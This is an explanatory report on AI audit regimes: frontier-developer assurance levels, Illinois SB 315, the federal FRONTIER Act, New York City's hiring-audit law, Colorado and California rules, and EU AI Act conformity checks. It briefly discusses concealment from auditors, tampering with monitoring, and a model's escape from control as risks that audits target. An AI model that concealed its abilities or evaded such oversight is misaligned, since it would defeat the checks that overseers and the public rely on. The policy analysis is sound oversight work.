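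An auditor can check a company's claims by rerunning a sample of its internal tests and comparing the results with the published ones. This can expose a company that ran many tests and reported only the favourable ones. Many developers also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The auditor can look for the weakest step and test it. The auditor should also be able to tell from the release records whether managers waited for the safety results before launching the model, and may learn from interviews whether they usually do.

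Brundage and colleagues divide such audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require more evidence and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; written statements; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
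| AAL-2, moderate: months | Partial access to internals; the option of removing safeguards; sample training logs; incident records; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of results | Secret models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
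| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Several separate audit teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 describes best practice as of January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues published the proposal. They admit that some other fields would not call AAL-1 an audit. They recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026, but they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They model AAL-4 on arms control because they think governments might one day need to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

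Auditors at every level would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

The levels are useful mainly because they stop anyone from presenting a three-week test as a full investigation. The costs are rough estimates, and nobody has shown that an AAL-2 audit catches more problems per dollar than several AAL-1 audits by different teams. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier auditing, and several of his co-authors belong to organisations that test models, which gives many of them an interest in the field's growth.

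### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Both parties strongly supported the bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its audit duty covers developers of such models that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to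 more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Bias in hiring falls outside this definition, so an employer could not treat a clean audit as evidence that the ranking tool is unbiased.

From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year on these terms:

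- **Access.** The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises.
- **Independence.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit terms include no cooling-off period for people who move between the two.
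- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but generally has to describe what it removed and why.
- **Penalties.** A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue.

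A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so the published report may be a stronger incentive. The auditor has to say whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The audit terms do not mention testing the model, so an auditor could satisfy them with documents and interviews, which would leave out much of the technical work in even an AAL-1 audit.

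The law also lets developers choose the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous. A company could set lax thresholds, follow them and get a good report. The privacy assessments that the German Marshall Fund criticised had the same weakness.

### How other rules compare

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same computing-power and revenue thresholds, and both require large developers to publish a safety framework. But neither requires an audit. Developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger.

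Those reporting duties have a large gap. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach of Hugging Face did not have to be reported under SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois uses a similar definition and would probably not have required a report either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on testing. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it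 could excuse a company that can't find one because it offers poor terms. Illinois requires a yearly check of the company's compliance but doesn't require outsiders to test its models.

The UK institute tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It has technical staff that few private auditors can match, but it can't demand access or block a launch. Canada's AI safety institute, set up in November 2024 mainly for research, can't compel an audit either. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, none of which is home to a frontier developer. Almost none of the evaluation bodies there could act on their findings, and only the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

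| Rule or body | Who is covered | Outside check | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | None required | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | None required | Not applicable |
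| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Independent model tests, with exceptions | Developer must show compliance with the AI Act another way |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree | Tests by government staff | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Developers that agree | Mainly research | None |

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national audit requirement. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original co-sponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would impose independent audits, incident reporting and other duties depending on the developer's size, and that one aim is to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

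Under the bill, according to Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, the government would license independent organisations to judge whether each very large developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. This is a harder question than the Illinois audits address, and a company could fail an audit because its thresholds were too lax. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on whether the audit firms remain independent of the AI industry.

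LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Late in November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals. The bill's supporters include OpenAI, as CBS News reported, and AVERI, whose US policy director praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits and incident reporting, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state's rules. For now, the federal government offers only a voluntary review of new frontier models, under an executive order that President Trump signed in June.

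### Auditing without a settled standard

The best argument for mandatory audits is that without them, companies set the terms of any outside investigation. After the Hugging Face breach, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could address only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A company with more to hide could have refused the investigation. Some details would help thieves or attackers if published, so somebody independent has to examine them in private.

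The main objection is that auditors have no settled standard to audit against. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, that phrase comes from financial auditing, where the standards cover matters such as planning, evidence and independence. They don't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or how many hours of elicitation are enough. Two competent auditors could examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions, which would encourage opinion shopping and audit-washing.

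There may also be too few auditors. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the developers. But Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, told lawmakers there was already a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and large accounting firms able to do the work, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. Lawmakers nevertheless moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

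Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke a firm's accreditation. King prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law, because Congress could not update the standards fast enough. Either approach would let the criteria change as auditors learn more, but a licence or accreditation would mean little until someone decided what counts as adequate.

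The objection is weaker against an audit that only checks whether a company ran the tests it described, waited for the results before releasing a model and reported the bad ones. An auditor doesn't need a theory of acceptable risk to check those things, and Illinois could reasonably require such audits now. Judging whether the company's thresholds are safe is harder. Until auditors have shared criteria for that, they should publish their reasons and say what evidence they couldn't get, instead of giving a simple pass or fail.

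## What United States law requires for automated decisions

No U.S. federal law requires companies in general to audit their AI systems. Congress has mostly regulated particular industries, such as banking, and particular harms, such as discrimination, whatever technology a company uses. An employer may therefore rank applicants with untested software, although rejected applicants can sue if the software discriminates. States and cities have added other duties. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes them as acting on their own in the absence of comprehensive national legislation. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers, but only for catastrophic risk.

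### Discrimination law and the NIST framework

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, another name for adverse impact. Rejected women who sued over the ranking tool would first have to show a substantial gap in selection rates. The employer would then have to prove that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, it could still lose if it had refused a less harmful alternative that served its needs.

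Title VII doesn't require employers to measure selection rates in advance. The threat of a lawsuit gives them some reason to do so, but also a reason not to, because if an audit finds a gap, plaintiffs may be able to use the audit in court.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. For the ranking tool, "govern" would mean deciding who is responsible for it, "map" would mean working out whom it affects and how it could fail, "measure" would mean testing it, and "manage" would mean deciding which problems to fix first. NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificates, so a company can claim to follow the framework after very little testing. Some states give the framework legal weight. Texas, for example, offers a defence to some companies that find their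 own violations through internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-known American audit requirement is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023. It covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. It applies only if the job is linked to an office in the city or the employment agency using the tool is located there. The law covers screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can therefore use an unaudited tool to search a résumé database and decide whom to invite to apply.

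Before using a covered tool, an employer needs a bias audit less than a year old. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The auditor also can't work for the employer or provider during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't license auditors. A provider can commission one audit for many customers, but each employer remains legally responsible. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on other employers' records only if it also gave the auditor its own. The rules don't set a minimum share of records that must come from that employer.

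The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The employer must then post a summary on its website that gives the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must keep the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

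Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool's use and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a disability accommodation, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to provide an alternative process. Employers can meet the notice requirement with a general notice on their careers page, which many applicants may never see.

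The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year at $1,500 a day would cost $547,500, although the law doesn't make clear whether the city should count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. The law requires no action after an audit, even if the impact ratio is 0.3, so an employer can't incur these penalties for a bad result. The city's discrimination laws still apply, but a different agency enforces them.

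### How employers decide that they are not covered

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An employer that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 70 is clearly covered. If it instead gives equal weight to the score, a recruiter's reading of the résumé and a short questionnaire, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. The employer can then conclude that it needs no audit, although the software is the same and may be just as biased. Recruiters may also rely on the score far more than the official weights suggest, and nobody outside the company can easily check this.

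*Null Compliance* (2024) names the resulting problem. An employer that has posted no audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate how many are breaking the law.

For that study, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The law lets employers send notices by post or email instead of posting them online, so the investigators probably missed some. Both numbers are still low for a city where many large companies use hiring software.

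The study also points to a financial reason for employers not to publish their audits. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines, and publishing poor ratios could help to start one. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 ratios in the early collection were above 0.8. This is compatible with 53% of the audits in their own collection having at least one lower ratio, because one audit can contain many ratios. An audit with 30 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being low, would have about a 71% chance of containing at least one.

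### What later checks found

Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours over 18 months and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though the audit requirement would not cover all such software. The researchers found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them, although audits are required every year. Some employers may have stopped using the tools, and the researchers may have missed some reports.

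The published reports were also hard to use. The law requires employers to state when they began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find this date in 86% of the audits. Some employers replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the public record. Several employers posted partly identical results, apparently because they shared an analysis, so an applicant couldn't tell how much a report reflected the employer's own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the city, which would publish them in one place. This would preserve old reports, but it wouldn't reveal employers that had decided the law didn't cover them.

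In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also found that the department had not used its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

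*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a firm that sells these audits, reports that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and public posting. These were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the Comptroller did not prove that 17 companies broke the law. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison is evidence of weak checking even among employers that had tried to comply. It does not cover the much larger number of employers that published nothing.

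The department had relied mostly on complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that it had not received a significant number (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number was poor evidence of compliance, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

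### The city's reply and enforcement since

Mayuga had already told the council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department again cited limited resources and denied there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

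It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints does little about employers whose applicants lack the information they need to complain.

The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former consumer-protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). That article lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's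 priorities and tells companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in an autumn speech Levine outlined a strategy of enforcing existing laws against AI companies. There is little public sign so far that this has led to penalties under Local Law 144. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

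### Colorado's reversal

Colorado tried a broader approach in its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, but later abandoned it. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies using these systems would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Unlike New York, Colorado would have required companies to consider age and disability as well as race and sex.

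The act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

Business critics objected to the cost of the assessments and the breadth of the risk-management duties. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. Groups on the other side wanted stronger consumer protection. Their best argument is that a rejected applicant sees only one decision, while an assessment can reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions before the tool harms anyone. New York's experience gives both sides some support. Employers there often avoided or mishandled a much smaller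 duty. This suggests that paperwork alone achieves little, but also that few employers will publish evidence of bias unless required to.

The new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces impact assessments with four main duties:

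- **Notice.** The employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool in the decision. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough.
- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used.
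- **Human review.** A rejected applicant can correct inaccurate data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the tool, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply accept the tool's output.
- **Records.** Employers and providers must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. Providers must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, known limitations, types of training data and important updates.

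These duties could help an applicant whose résumé the software misread. The records would also help an auditor reconstruct a decision. But nobody has to compare selection rates, so a tool could reject women at twice the rate of men even if the employer sent every applicant an accurate explanation.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the first year, which won't pay for many technical investigations. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws. Courts will divide fault in those cases between the employer and the provider, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

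### California's risk assessments

California requires a version of the assessment that Colorado dropped. Under California Privacy Protection Agency regulations in force since January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risks before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. They must weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy, which include discrimination, and describe their safeguards. They have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the rules took effect.

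The business does these assessments itself, so they are not independent audits, and the public doesn't see them. The business must send the agency summary information, starting in April 2028, and hand over a full assessment if the agency asks. From January 2027 it must also notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them if a person who understands the output considers it along with other information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that gives equal weight to a score, a résumé and a questionnaire could therefore fall outside both New York's and California's rules. Colorado's rules would probably cover that employer, because they apply to tools whose output affects the outcome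 and is more than a trivial factor.

Separate employment regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They don't require bias tests, but they make the quality and results of any testing relevant in a discrimination case. In Illinois, the Human Rights Act has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required notice to workers since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

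### Federal agencies' own assessments

The federal government asks more of its own agencies than of private employers. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool that an agency used to reject job applicants would probably qualify.

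Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data and likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. It had a year to meet these requirements or stop using systems that did not comply.

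This is an internal review, not an outside audit. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would, for instance, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The president can also change the policy without Congress. The Trump administration issued M-25-21 to replace a Biden-era memorandum that put more emphasis on equity and discrimination.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

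In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. He argued that such liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that intent is hard to prove, especially when a model has learned a pattern that nobody chose. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, and the Justice Department criticized the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule in its 2026 opinion.

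An executive order can't repeal Title VII, which has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991. Applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. But a federal agency can demand records and pay for experts, while a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement therefore shifts much of the work of finding biased tools to people who have little access to those tools.

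### Mobley v. Workday

One such applicant is Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

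Workday argued that it was not the employer and so could not be liable under employment law. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because those employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join.

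In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The lawsuit alleges disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called this "odd", since Workday is based there, and suggested that the company's reasoning would expose it to the laws of every other state (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

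So far the court has decided only that the claims can go forward, not whether Workday's tools discriminate. The case could still reach problems that Local Law 144 misses, because Mobley is suing a provider over age and disability discrimination. The New York law puts no audit duty on providers and leaves out both age and disability. Plaintiffs can also use the court's power to demand internal documents and data that few outside auditors can get. But litigation is slow, and more than three years after Mobley sued, nobody has established in court whether the tools were biased.

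### Federal efforts to override state laws

Companies that operate nationally complain that rules vary from state to state, and the three different definitions in New York City, Colorado and California give that complaint some support. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

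President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It criticised Colorado's original act by name, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* describes the order as a complication for companies there. The order did not itself cancel any state law, which would require an act of Congress or a court ruling.

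As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that broadly overrides state and city AI rules. The FRONTIER Act remains a proposal, and its audits wouldn't cover hiring. Employers still have to follow the state and city rules, and those in Colorado should prepare for January 1 unless a court intervenes. A single national standard could be cheaper to follow and might cover more applicants. But if Congress blocked the state and city rules without replacing them, an employer in New York City would no longer need to have its ranking tool audited.

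## How the European Union checks high-risk systems and large platforms

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems in much the same way as EU law regulates lifts and pressure vessels. Before selling a system, the provider must show that it meets legal requirements, sign a declaration and attach a CE mark, the symbol found on many goods sold in Europe. National authorities then police the market. For most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the provider does the checking itself, and its duties begin on December 2, 2027. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms to hire outside auditors every year.

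### Why the ranking tool is high-risk

An annex to the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems meant to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an American provider of such a system has to comply if it sells the system in the EU or if an employer there uses its rankings of candidates.

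A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts résumés into a single file format might qualify for this exception. The ranking tool wouldn't, because the exception never covers profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. An employer therefore can't avoid the EU law by giving the score less weight in its decisions, although it can avoid New York City's law that way.

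### Building and documenting the tool

The provider must manage risks throughout the tool's life. It has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before the tool goes on sale, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act lets the provider choose the thresholds, so one company might require an impact ratio of 0.9 and another might accept 0.7, although both would still have to obey discrimination law.

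The data used to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This can require data on race, religion or health, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The AI Act lets providers use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner, and may not give other parties access to it. The restriction on access could make it difficult for an outside auditor to repeat the provider's test. Sex and age are not in the specially protected category, so comparing men with women is easier than comparing ethnic groups.

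The results go into the technical documentation, along with the main design choices, the origin of the data and the test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign. The provider keeps this file for ten years. With such a file, auditors in New York could answer many of the questions they have to leave unanswered, such as which data the provider used and how well the tool works for particular groups.

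The tool must also record events automatically. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. This minimum may be too short for hiring. If the tool rejected an applicant in March and she complained in October, the employer could already have deleted the logs needed to reconstruct the decision.

The design must also allow people to understand the tool's limits, overrule it and stop it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum figure. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the tool resistant to attacks such as tampering with the training data.

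### The internal check and the CE mark

The provider then carries out the conformity assessment. For a hiring tool, this is a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside party. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets them too, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool match the documentation.

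If the provider is satisfied that the tool complies, it signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance, and adds the CE mark. The mark on a hiring tool is therefore the provider's own claim, not a certificate from an independent tester.

The provider must also register the tool in an EU database. The public entry includes the tool's purpose, the countries where it is available, the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions must give the tool's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups, so they may be useful to applicants and researchers. The technical documentation and the test reports stay private.

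### After the sale

The provider must keep collecting data on how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so evidence that the tool had discriminated unlawfully could require a report even if nobody was physically harmed.

The employer also has duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool. If the employer has reason to think the tool puts applicants' rights at risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities.

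A tool needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the underlying language model could easily qualify, but changing the colour scheme would not. Providers have some incentive to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment, so that fewer count as unforeseen. An employer that substantially modifies the tool, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties.

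### When a notified body must take part

A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Whether one has to be involved depends on the kind of system:

| System | Who checks it before sale | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Listed biometric uses: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
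| All other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

A notified body must assess a biometric system if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or if the provider hasn't applied them in full. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body checks the restricted part. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

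Manufacturers can sometimes avoid an outside check of a product by following the standards for it. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can avoid the check only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

Assessment by a notified body is much closer to an independent audit than internal control is. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can have full access to the training and test data if needed. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. Its certificates last up to four years for listed uses and five for AI in products, and it carries out periodic audits during that time.

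### The case against self-assessment

In the internal check, the company that profits from selling the tool also chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. It might overlook a fault that its engineers had missed, or choose lenient thresholds to meet a launch date. Rejected applicants can't see the file, and no outsider has to read it before the tool goes on sale.

The same problem arises earlier, when a provider decides that its system is not high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to stop requiring these providers to register their systems. Consumer groups, civil society organisations and the EU's data protection authorities objected. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, argued that the classification should not remain solely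 internal. The final law still requires providers to register these systems, but with less information.

The case for self-assessment is partly practical, because the provider knows the tool best and notified bodies probably could not examine every hiring, education and credit system without long delays. The provider also takes a legal risk when it signs the declaration. National authorities can demand its documentation and data, and its source code if other evidence is insufficient. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

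These powers will deter careless providers only if authorities use them. New York City's enforcers missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found in the same audits, and many EU countries were late in naming the authorities responsible for the AI Act. Internal control seems defensible for hiring tools if authorities regularly select some of them and repeat the provider's tests, without waiting for complaints. The Act also lets the Commission extend outside checks to hiring and other listed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the checks.

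### What harmonised standards do

A provider can't easily test a system against words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative". Harmonised standards are supposed to make such requirements more specific. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission assesses them. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity.

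The presumption moves much of the burden of proof from the provider to the authority, but it covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that followed a standard on logging would not be presumed to meet the requirements on bias. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not create a presumption by itself, because that standard was not written for the Act's requirements. Providers don't have to follow harmonised standards, but those that don't must explain in the technical documentation how their own solutions meet the law.

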